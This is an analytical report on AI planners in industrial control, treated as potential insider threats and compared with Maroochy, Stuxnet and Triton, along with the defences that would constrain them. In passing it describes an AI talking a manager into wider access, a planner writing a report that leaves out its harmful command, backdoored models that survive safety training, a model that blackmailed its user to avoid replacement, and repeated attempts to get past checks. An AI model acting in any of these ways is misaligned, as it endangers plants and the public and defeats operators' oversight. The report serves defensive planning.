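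Several authors have compared AI agents with insiders, though mostly with ordinary organisations in mind. In *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They argue that the definition works equally well for AI if "entity" replaces "person". Martin used to run the British agency that advised on protecting national infrastructure, and Mercer is a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) goes further and calls the analogy with human insiders "precise".

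*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites Stuxnet in connection with cyber attacks that AI may make more frequent and more damaging, and treats a sudden loss of control over AI as a separate risk. Stuxnet's makers were more like an attacker who uses AI to break into a plant than like a planner that the plant's owner installed.

### Boden, Stuxnet and a planner compared

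The planner in this table is an LLM that chooses setpoints, like the one Vyas and colleagues tested.

| Feature | Boden | Stuxnet | AI planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the plant | About two years supervising the installation | Detailed plant data built into the code | Whatever the owner supplies, possibly more than any one engineer remembers |
| Authority to command | Ended before the attacks; he used a stolen station computer | None; it took over controllers that had it | Current, within limits the owner sets |
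| Influence over displays | Suppressed alarms and sent false reports | Hid the true state of the process | Usually none over sensors, but it may write reports and explanations |
| Power to alter protection | No known use | Took over the centrifuges' valve protection | None unless someone grants it |
| Motive | Revenge, or perhaps a consulting job | Its makers wanted to delay uranium enrichment | An outside attacker's aims, or aims acquired in training |
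| Patience | Returned for weeks | Waited for weeks between attacks | Doesn't tire, but may not stick to a long plan |
| Speed | One person at a laptop | Automatic, though the damage took minutes or hours | Can revise a plan in seconds; the process still sets the pace |
| Number of copies | One | About 100,000 infected computers, few of them targets | One for every plant that installs the same model |
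| Response to deterrence | Faced prison and attacked anyway | None, though its makers could fear exposure | No known equivalent of fearing prison |

### What the owner hands over

Boden needed stolen equipment, and Stuxnet's makers had to get their code onto the right computers. A planner has neither problem, because the owner connects it to the plant, describes the equipment to it and gives it permission to act. Its sabotage would be harder to expose than Boden's, because its commands would be valid and logged as coming from an authorised sender.

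The owner also sets the limits of that authority. A planner that can only choose setpoints cannot rewrite a controller's program, as Stuxnet did. But these limits can weaken over time. Martin and Mercer describe "privilege creep", in which employees collect more access than their jobs require, and suggest that an AI system could persuade a manager to extend its access by claiming that it cannot do its work otherwise. Even without such persuasion, an engineer tired of copying the planner's suggested program changes by hand might connect it to the engineering workstation, which would let it reprogram controllers.

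Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD (2026), also expects these permissions to grow. It tells organisations to begin with lower-risk uses before they expand an agent's autonomy and privileges. The advice is sensible, but it means a planner that is little like Stuxnet when a plant installs it may be more like Stuxnet a few years later.

### Reports, records and tests

A planner that writes the shift report can mislead operators without falsifying a reading. Suppose sewage reaches the float switch because the planner stopped the pump too early. The planner might truthfully report heavy rain and a brief high level but leave out the stop command. This deception is weaker than Stuxnet's because an operator can still find the stop command in the command log, but it becomes more effective as operators come to rely on the report.

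Owners of an AI planner have an advantage that the engineers at Maroochy lacked, because they can record everything that enters and leaves it, as long as they keep the record where the planner cannot edit it. After an incident, investigators can give a copy of the planner the same inputs a hundred times and count how often it sends the harmful command, which nobody could have done with Boden. The count would not necessarily explain why the planner sent the command, and Martin and Mercer warn that the reasoning a model writes out may not describe how it reached its answer.

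The owner can also test a planner before it controls anything. If it sends no harmful command in 300 independent tests, the owner can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 1 per cent, but only in situations like those in the tests. The *Systematic Survey* argues that no test before use can detect an "agentic insider threat", its term for an agent that behaves correctly in tests and goes wrong only in use. This claim is true by definition, but it does not show that such planners exist, and tests can still catch planners that misbehave more openly.

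Stuxnet's speed attack did not begin for almost 13 days, so a week-long trial of an infected controller would have found nothing. A test could similarly miss a delayed attack by a language model. Martin and Mercer cite an experiment in which researchers trained models to act in covertly malicious ways, and later safety training did not remove the behaviour.

Replacing a suspect planner is much easier than prosecuting a contractor, but it may not remove the cause. If someone has tampered with the plant database or the standing instructions, the new planner will have the same problem.

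### Motive, patience and deterrence

Several of the people who attacked American plants had recently resigned or lost their jobs, and the council had refused to hire Boden. Martin and Mercer write that AI systems do not "take out grievances against their manager". *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) similarly attributes the insider risk from agents to their autonomy, whereas traditional insider threats depend on human motivation. A planner therefore lacks what may be the most common human motive for sabotage, and its owner gets no warning from a resignation or dispute before an attack.

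The *Systematic Survey* compares a misaligned agent with employees who appear loyal but have absorbed a subtly wrong version of the organisation's goals. None of the attackers in the court records from Maroochy and the American plants is known to have been like that, so calling the analogy precise is too strong, at least for industrial sabotage.

Stuxnet could work slowly because it ran without supervision. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) uses judgement to rate eleven incidents by how much control people kept over the weapon, on a scale up to 1. Stuxnet has the highest overall rating, 0.44, but only 0.29 for people's ability to override it. The paper points out that nobody reviews a set of targets continuously for five years. The owner of an AI planner is in a better position than Stuxnet's makers were, and can disconnect the planner if the plant can run without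 it.

A planner doesn't get bored, but to carry out a complicated plan over months, it would have to act consistently across thousands of separate decisions. Some damage doesn't require such a plan. The planner that wore out the tank's valve in ten weeks only had to prefer short filling cycles at each decision.

Of the defences against human insiders, deterrence carries over least well to an AI planner. Martin and Mercer suggest aiming it at outsiders, by persuading them that the organisation would catch any attempt to plant or manipulate an AI insider. Threatening the AI system itself could backfire. They mention a test in which a model blackmailed its user when the only alternative was to accept being replaced. They acknowledge that the test was contrived, but it gives no reason to expect that the prospect of replacement would deter a planner from misbehaving.

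### Speed and copies

An AI planner's speed would help it more in getting past defences than in causing physical damage. A planner that decides in one second can't fill a sewage well any faster than Boden could. But if a check rejects its proposal, it might submit another ten seconds later, and could make 360 attempts in an hour. However, 360 rejections would also be a much clearer warning than anything the Maroochy engineers had in January 2000.

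The most important difference may be that a supplier could install the same AI planner in hundreds of plants, each time at the owner's request. Boden could be in only one car at a time, and nearly all of Stuxnet's copies reached computers that were of no use to its makers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes AI agents as combining "the hard parts of both" insider and outsider threats, because they have broad access like employees and can act on a large scale like outsiders.

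A utility can reasonably assume that a hundred human operators won't all turn against it on the same night, but it can't assume this about a hundred copies of one planner. The same malicious text or flaw could affect every copy, even if the copies never communicated. On the other hand, a flaw discovered at one plant is a warning to every other plant that uses the planner, whereas catching Travnichek in Kansas did not help expose Gallo in California.

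### Whether a planner needs intent to count as an attacker

Some would reject the whole comparison, arguing that sabotage requires an intention to harm and that a planner that sends bad commands is merely unreliable. *Neuro-Agentic Control* treats the problem as unreliability, identifying the danger of using an LLM in plant control as hallucination, or confident but false output. Even Martin and Mercer, who count AI systems as possible insiders, argue that misleading answers from LLMs do not indicate deceitful intent, because the models lack human-like consciousness or self-awareness.

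The most detailed evidence for the reliability view comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They tested whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong outcome or by behaving inconsistently. In most of the tests they gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how widely the answers scatter around their average. Suppose the right start level for a sewage pump is 2.0 metres. A planner that always chooses 2.5 has a bias of 0.5 and no variance, while one that chooses 1.5 half the time and 2.5 the other half has variance but no bias. Both have a mean squared error of 0.25. At a utility with a hundred stations, the first planner would raise the level at all of them, while the second would raise it at only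 some of them at any one time.

Hägele and colleagues tested models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. They infer that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The inference is weaker than the measurements, because the models date from 2025 and the main tests had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues worry that bias would dominate where the training objective is badly specified. In a plant, "keep the level reading below 2.0 metres" is a badly specified goal if the planner can change the reading.

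*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical blog post, argues that the paper's incoherence measure gives the share of error due to variance, not how large the error is, so an almost perfect model could count as highly incoherent. It also objects that the paper more or less assumes away deliberately deceptive models. A reply from the paper's side conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for AI safety.

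A stronger reply to the reliability view is that defences have to withstand the worst sequence of commands, whatever its cause. The proof that a limiter can keep a tank from overflowing used no facts about the planner's aims. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes a defence for robots run by LLMs, assumes that an adversary fully controls the planner, so that safety does not depend on how well any particular model behaves. Control Global's *Malicious vs unintentional cyber incidents* points out that attacks and accidents often make equipment fail in the same way, and that a skilled attacker can make one look like the other, so an owner may have to wait a long time for proof of intent.

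Some insider-risk specialists no longer treat malice as essential either. *The Unwitting Accomplice Behind the Modern Insider Threat*, published by ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors and security staff, attributes most insider incidents to a combination of access, convenience and weak oversight. Chin and colleagues argue that an AI can cause people to lose control through disruption alone, without gaining control itself.

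Intent still changes which failures engineers have to consider. *Safety Versus Security*, a paper Clements and StJohn-Green wrote for the nuclear industry, explains that safety analysis typically examines accidental failures one system at a time or in well-understood groups. An adversary can make all the backup pumps fail at the same moment. Suppose a spill at the pumping station requires three things to go wrong in the same hour: the main pump stops, the standby pump is off, and the siren is silent. If each happens by chance in one hour out of a hundred, independently of the others, all three coincide about once in 114 years. An adversarial planner with access to all three could cause them together on the first wet night. A good reliability record is therefore weak evidence of protection against sabotage, even though the same physical limit might prevent both accidental and deliberate spills.

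Designing for the worst case can also block good commands. A rule that forbids the planner to stop the pump while the well is high would prevent one kind of sabotage, but stopping the pump is the right response if the outlet pipe has burst. If a planner sends one command a minute and the limiter wrongly blocks one in a thousand, that makes about 1.4 wrongly blocked commands a day. If the plant switches to a simpler controller for half an hour after each block, the planner is out of use for 3 per cent of the time.

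*AuthGuard-R* also covers an adversary who sends repeated invalid commands or false emergency claims so that the defence itself stops the robot from working. The *Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* traces the risky behaviour to the same planning and execution abilities that make agents useful, so restricting that behaviour tends to limit their usefulness too. These drawbacks are easiest to justify when the defences guard against the few outcomes that nobody could accept, such as an explosion. For small losses, it may be enough to treat the planner as unreliable rather than hostile.

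### A small sample of famous cases

Maroochy and Stuxnet are well known partly because they were unusual. *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025) lists an attack on a German steel mill as only the second publicly documented cyberattack, after Stuxnet, to physically destroy industrial equipment. Even that count may be too high, since the evidence that Stuxnet broke centrifuges is circumstantial. *Threat-based Security Controls to Protect Industrial Control Systems* (2025) finds that most cyberattacks on operational technology began in ordinary IT systems, which suggests that a contractor with a stolen station computer is not the typical attacker.

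Attacks that begin in the office network can still end in a trusted position. The intruders in Ukraine started with deceptive emails and reached the operators' consoles, and Triton's intruders went from the office network to an engineering workstation. The American court cases also show that an attacker needs neither fame nor unusual skill. These cases establish that trusted positions are dangerous, but they don't establish how often a planner would turn against its plant, because nobody has a sample of plants that planners have run for years.

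### What Stuxnet's makers had to pay for

Stuxnet's makers needed detailed intelligence about Natanz and almost certainly the resources of a state. Access alone would not have been enough, because a controller can accept a valid command that has no lasting effect on the process, as *PLCBench* (2026) notes. *Cyber security of OT networks* treats Stuxnet as the precedent for later attacks by states on critical infrastructure. On this view, Stuxnet is a poor guide to what commercial software might do.

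A planner would not have to gather that intelligence, but it would have no spare machines to break in rehearsal. Langner believes Stuxnet's makers had some. A planner with a simulator could rehearse on that, but the rehearsal would be only as accurate as the simulator's model of damage, and most simulators are built to model normal operation. A planner that cannot change sensor readings would also have difficulty hiding the effects of an attack.

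The cost of Stuxnet is therefore a good reason to doubt that a planner could soon attack delicate machinery as precisely and covertly, but a much weaker reason to dismiss simpler sabotage. Boden had no state backing, and a planner at a pumping station would need to know little more than that the well overflows twelve and a half minutes after the pump should have started, a figure its owner may well have put in its database.

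## Which defences would have changed the outcome

Some defences that would have worked against earlier attackers are useless against an adversarial planner whose owner has given it valid credentials, while others would work just as well. The table compares seven defences against the attackers in four cases and against such a planner.

Each verdict in the table assumes that the plant had installed the defence and used it properly, and that the attackers had kept to the same plan. Attackers adapt, so the table probably overstates how well the defences would have worked, especially against Stuxnet, whose makers could have redesigned it for a better-protected plant. Nobody has identified a site where fast16 ran, so its column covers what the code was built to do. The Triton column covers whether the intruders could have put their program on the safety controllers and kept it there unnoticed.

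| Measure | Maroochy | Stuxnet | fast16 | Triton | Planner with valid credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticated commands | Probably stop it, if someone cancels the stolen computer's key | No effect | No effect | Little effect | No effect |
| Narrow permissions and prompt revocation | Little effect without authentication | Delay it at most | Slow its spread | Might stop it | Limit its reach; revocation ends the attack once someone suspects it |
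| Limits on value, rate and number of operations | Limit it, if radio commands can't change the limits | Probably stop the high-speed attack; less use against the rest | No effect | Little effect | Stop the harms that engineers foresaw |
| Independent measurement | Reveals which wells are filling | Probably reveals it | Reveals it, if a clean computer repeats the calculation | Little effect before an accident | Reveals the harm but not the cause |
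| Protection hardware that nobody can reprogram over the network | Probably prevents the spill | Probably limits it | No effect | Stops it | Stops the outcomes it covers |
| Logs the actor cannot edit | Reveal it weeks earlier | Might reveal it | Might reveal its spread | Probably reveal it after the first shutdown | Supply evidence, usually afterwards |
| Trained manual operation | Limited the damage, but not enough | Little effect | No effect | Little effect | Lets the owner disconnect the planner |

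Most of these measures do nothing about fast16 because they protect commands, and fast16 sent none.

### Proof of who sent a command

Boden had a genuine station computer, so authentication would have stopped him only if someone had noticed that the computer was missing from Hunter Watertech's stores and cancelled its key.

It would have done much less against the other attackers. Stuxnet and Triton both ran malicious software on legitimate devices. Stuxnet sent its speed commands to the frequency converters from their usual controller, and Triton reached the safety controllers from the plant's own engineering workstation.

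Authentication can expose an impostor such as Boden, but a planner that the owner installed will always pass the check, even when its command floods the street. Protecting against such a planner requires limits on what any accepted command can do and measurements of what the command did.

Authentication is still worth having at a plant with a planner. It stops an outsider from sending commands in the planner's name, and stops the planner from using an operator's identity to get around its own limits.

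Permissions limit which commands a genuine sender may give. A planner for pumping stations might be allowed to choose start and stop levels but not to change alarm settings, sensor calibration or controller programs. These limits also reduce flexibility, since a planner that can command only ten of a hundred stations cannot prepare the whole network for a storm.

Revoking access promptly would have been the cheapest defence in several of the American cases. Changing a shared password would have kept Travnichek out of the Kansas water plant. It would not have stopped Gallo, who had installed his own route into the Discovery Bay plant. An owner can close such a route only if someone has recorded it, and unrecorded routes seem to be common. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), a survey of 330 professionals for the training company SANS, found that 31 per cent had no formal central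 inventory of remote connection points, or no inventory at all.

Revoking a planner's access means disconnecting it, and the owner needs to be able to do so without the supplier's help. CISA advises owners to have their contracts state when they can disable AI features, and to ask whether a product can work without a constant connection to its vendor.

Old equipment is the main obstacle to both authentication and tighter permissions. John Strand, who owns a security company, thinks the usual recommendations are good but come 15 or 20 years late, because many plants cannot easily replace their systems, and some cannot even isolate them without serious operational problems (*New report urges stronger OT security*, The IT Nerd, 2026).

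### How IEC 62443 grades attackers

Owners can use the IEC 62443 standards to decide how much of this protection to buy. According to IEC, which develops the series with a committee of automation specialists, the standards define four security levels, each matched to the strength of a possible attacker. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* adds a level 0, for systems that need no protection. The descriptions below follow Schneider Electric's *IEC 62443 Standard*, a page of product documentation.

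| Level | Skills | Motivation | Means and resources | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None; a mistake | Unintentional; one individual | Someone who breaks a rule casually or by accident |
| 2 | General | Low | Simple; an isolated individual | Hacker or cybercriminal |
| 3 | Specific to industrial control | Moderate | Sophisticated attack; a hacker group | Hacktivist or terrorist |
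| 4 | Specific to industrial control | High | Sophisticated campaign; multidisciplinary teams | Nation state |

Stuxnet belongs at level 4. Boden is harder to place because he was an isolated individual, as at level 2, but had industrial skills found only at levels 3 and 4 in the table. A utility that prepared for lone attackers with general skills would have underestimated him.

A planner fits the scale even less well. Its honest mistakes belong at level 1, but the same planner controlled by a foreign state belongs at level 4. If it has harmful aims of its own, nobody can say whether its motivation is low, moderate or high. The scale grades what attackers bring and leaves out the access they already have, which is the planner's main advantage.

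The standard is more useful than a single level would be, because owners divide a plant into zones and choose a separate level for each of seven requirements. IEC gives an example with level 3 for identification and authentication, control over use, system integrity and availability, level 2 for restricted data flow, and level 1 for confidentiality and timely response to events. Those levels might satisfy an owner worried about outsiders, but level 1 for timely response looks too low for a zone that contains a planner, since the planner will always pass the identity checks and staff will depend on noticing what it does.

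O'Reilly's *Appendix 5 Additions to the IEC 62433 Standard* lists a requirement that software and devices, as well as people, identify themselves from level 2 upwards. A planner would therefore have its own identity, and an owner could set limits specific to it. Where old equipment cannot meet a requirement, the standard allows a compensating measure. For example, a utility might put a newer device in front of a twenty-year-old controller to check messages for it.

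### Limits below the planner

The most important limits are those set in a device the planner cannot change. Three kinds are useful at the pumping station: a maximum start level (for example, 2.4 metres), a maximum rate at which the planner can raise that level (10 centimetres an hour), and a maximum number of pump starts it can cause (six an hour).

The limit on value leaves operators time to respond. If the planner chooses 2.4 metres and the pump then fails, they have about nine minutes before the well overflows, instead of twelve and a half. The limit on rate makes the planner take four hours to go from 2.0 to 2.4 metres, so operators have time to see the trend. The limit on the number of pump starts prevents wear. Without it, a pump that lifts 40 litres a second would start 36 times an hour if the planner set the start and stop levels 10 centimetres apart, compared with three times an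 hour at the normal settings.

These limits work the same way whatever the planner's motive, provided that the limiter has accurate readings, a correct model and unaltered settings. They can't prevent a kind of harm that nobody thought of.

Against Stuxnet, a fixed ceiling of 1,100 Hz on the frequency converters would have held the force on the rotors to about 10 per cent above normal, compared with about 80 per cent at the commanded speed. The ceiling would have had to be a physical setting, because Stuxnet's commands switched off the converters' own safety controls. It would not have stopped the low-speed attack. Limiting how fast the rotors could slow down might have made that attack worse by keeping them longer at the speeds at which they vibrate.

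For the valve attack, engineers could have limited how many centrifuges the controller could isolate at once. But isolating centrifuges was also how the plant contained a crash. If 20 machines broke together and the limit was 10, 10 broken machines would have stayed connected to the rest.

The pumping station has a milder version of the same problem. Before a storm, a planner might sensibly lower the start level from 2.0 to 1.2 metres to make room. If the limit of 10 centimetres an hour applied in both directions, the change would take eight hours. The extra room is 8,000 litres, or nearly seven minutes of normal inflow. Engineers could restrict only increases and let the start level fall quickly, but then they would need a separate limit to keep the pump from running dry.

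### Readings and hardware outside the planner's reach

An independent level gauge at each Maroochy station, reporting by telephone instead of through the council's radio network, would have told the crews which wells were close to overflowing. It would not have stopped Boden, but the crews might have reached the right station in time. At Natanz, a separate speed sensor or pressure gauge with its own display would have contradicted the normal readings.

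The Triton case is different because the process was running normally. A second pressure gauge would have shown the same reading as the first while the safety controllers were losing their ability to respond. Engineers can find that kind of attack only by checking the protection system itself, for instance by comparing its program with a copy kept elsewhere.

CISA recommends training staff to check an AI system's output against other sources, including vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. This is some of its most useful guidance, because a planner that writes a misleading report cannot change what an operator hears standing next to the pump. But someone has to go and listen, and extra instruments also break. If a utility adds one gauge at each of a hundred stations and each gauge fails once every five years, it will have 20 more faults a year to investigate,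 most of which will at first look like conflicting water-level readings.

Protection hardware does more, because it acts without waiting for a person. A float switch wired directly to a standby pump would probably have prevented the Maroochy spill, because Boden's commands went through the station computer, which this circuit would have bypassed. A pressure switch wired to the exhaust valves would have let gas out of the Natanz cascades as the pressure rose. The key switches on the Saudi safety controllers would have kept Triton out if staff had left them all in the run position.

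The Saudi plant had already bought that protection. Abrams and Weiss report a similar lesson that Robert Stringfellow had drawn from Maroochy, that plants often do not implement security controls or use them properly. An alarm that sounds whenever a key is out of the run position would be a cheap improvement, as long as it does not depend on the controllers it monitors.

Hardware that nobody can reprogram remotely is also slow to change. If an engineer needs an hour to move each float switch, changing the trip level at a hundred stations takes a hundred hours plus travel, whereas making the change through the SCADA software takes minutes.

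False trips are the other cost. At a pumping station, one means that a standby pump runs for no reason. At a refinery, it can stop production for days, as Triton's accidental shutdown did. Engineers reduce the problem by fitting three sensors and tripping only when two agree. If each sensor has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly calling for a trip, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least two do so is

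3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03 per cent. The same calculation applies to failures to respond: if each sensor misses a real danger 1 per cent of the time, the group misses it about 0.03 per cent of the time. The benefit largely disappears if all three sensors pass through one device that an attacker can alter.

### Records that the planner cannot edit

Logging radio commands from the start could have shortened the Maroochy investigation by weeks. After Triton caused the first shutdown at the Saudi plant, a protected record of changes to the safety controllers would have shown that a new program, which nobody at the plant had ordered, had been installed minutes before the shutdown. The specialists who missed the attack in June might then have recognised it two months before the second shutdown.

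Such records need to leave the control system over a one-way link. CISA recommends one-way links for data that AI systems use on the business network, so that the AI has no permanent route back into the plant. They also suit logs, because a planner can't alter an entry after it has crossed the link.

Detailed records of remote sessions are still uncommon. In Christopher's survey, no more than 13 per cent of respondents had fully introduced session recording, and no more than 13 per cent had fully introduced a requirement for someone to approve each session as it happens. The main reasons respondents gave for incomplete remote-access controls were a lack of money, time and staff (60 per cent) and old equipment (46 per cent).

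Harmful commands are hard to pick out in a planner's logs because all its commands are authorised, so staff or software must look for a suspicious pattern. CISA tells owners to compare the number of false alarms with how often the real problem occurs. Suppose a planner sends one command a minute and one command a year is sabotage. A monitor that wrongly flags one harmless command in a thousand would produce about 525 false alarms for each real one. An operator who has checked hundreds of harmless alerts may dismiss the one that matters, so logs are more useful for explaining sabotage than for preventing it.

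### What official guidance asks for

The main official document on AI in industrial control is still the joint guidance that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025. It is voluntary, and its version history lists only the first edition. The American agencies' guidance of October 2026 covers the sandboxes in which developers test models, so it adds little for a plant owner.

CISA asks owners to keep people involved in active control and to consider whether an established technology would do the job before they choose AI. It advises owners that go ahead with AI to test the system away from production, first in simple simulations and later with real controllers in the loop. They should also set safe operating bounds, and thresholds at which the plant goes back to conventional automation. Their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

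The guidance therefore supports most of the measures that would work against a planner with valid credentials. Its list of risks, which it describes as incomplete, covers manipulation by outsiders, poor data, models that become less accurate over time, and false output, but not a system with harmful aims of its own. That omission makes little difference to bounds and fallback, which work regardless of motive.

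CISA suggests that operators ask for a clear account of how the AI reached its decision, so that they can check the decision. An adversarial planner would write that account itself. CISA also acknowledges that it is unclear whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial use. An operator who approves each setpoint could judge it better with an independent reading and a prediction from a simulator that the planner cannot alter.

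Approval also takes time. CISA warns that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. If an operator needs two minutes to check each proposal and the planner sends one a minute, the operator will either fall behind or stop reading them. Requiring approval only for changes beyond a set size would keep the workload manageable, but would leave small changes to the automatic limits.

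The agencies also note that international technical standards for AI are aimed mostly at office computing, and that AI systems may not meet the strict safety standards of critical infrastructure. So an owner can't yet rely on certification alone when buying a planner.

### Running the plant by hand

Every plan to disconnect a planner depends on having another way to run the plant. The best-known figure on this appears in a report of 17 November 2026 by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, which said that only 15 per cent of survey respondents could fully sustain manual operation for more than 48 hours. The IT Nerd, which relays the figure, attributes it to a SANS survey.

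SANS (2026) had presented that survey a week earlier. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) summarises the question, which was whether critical processes could sustain safe production by hand for more than 48 hours without central control software. Of 696 respondents, 15 per cent said they were fully capable, 34 per cent said partially, and 40 per cent did not know.

Zorz describes the 696 respondents as the people who would run the manual controls, whereas Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, calls them industrial security professionals. Hinton's description is more likely to be right, because the largest groups in the previous year's survey were security analysts, managers and architects. So some of those who answered "don't know" may work at plants whose operators do know. Even among respondents who gave a definite answer, only a quarter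 said their plants were fully capable of running by hand. A security team that doesn't know whether its plant can do so is badly placed to decide when to disconnect something.

Senior security executives in the same survey project were much more confident. All who answered expected production to continue if attackers took over the company's office systems, and 62 per cent expected to rely on manual controls for a time. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because losing the office network is a smaller problem than losing the control software. Hinton also points out that the two groups answered different questions, and that SANS did not say how many executives took part.

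In an older survey, by SANS in 2023, 56 per cent of organisations had a documented and practised plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during a cyber incident. That seems more encouraging, but the two surveys do not show that plants have become worse at keeping up safe production, because having such a plan does not mean that staff can do so for more than two days.

According to Hinton, only 29 per cent of the 2026 respondents test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16 per cent have never formally tested them. Among organisations that tested every year and had built control systems fully into their continuity plans, 46 per cent expected to recover within a day, against 27 per cent overall. These recovery times are the organisations' own estimates, and better-run plants may simply be more likely to hold tests.

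Manual operation restored power within hours in Ukraine, where crews drove to the substations, but at Maroochy, workers who ran pumps by hand could not keep up. Part of the reason is that a crew can move on once it has closed a circuit breaker, while a sewage well keeps filling. The example well would overflow 22 and a half minutes after a crew pumped it down to 0.8 metres and left. One crew could look after perhaps two such stations, so a utility with a hundred would need about 50 crews.

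Disconnecting a planner doesn't always mean running everything by hand. If the planner only chooses setpoints, the controllers can return to fixed levels of 2.0 and 0.8 metres and work as they did before it was installed. The SANS question describes a worse situation, in which the central control software is gone too. For a planner, conventional automation is probably a more important fallback than manual operation, provided that the owner keeps it working and stores the old settings where the planner can't change them.

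People are still needed to notice the problem, make the switch and deal with whatever the planner has already done. In the 2026 survey, 68 per cent of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. A planner that performs well for years would therefore leave operators less able to take over if it turned against the plant, unless they regularly ran the plant with the planner switched off.
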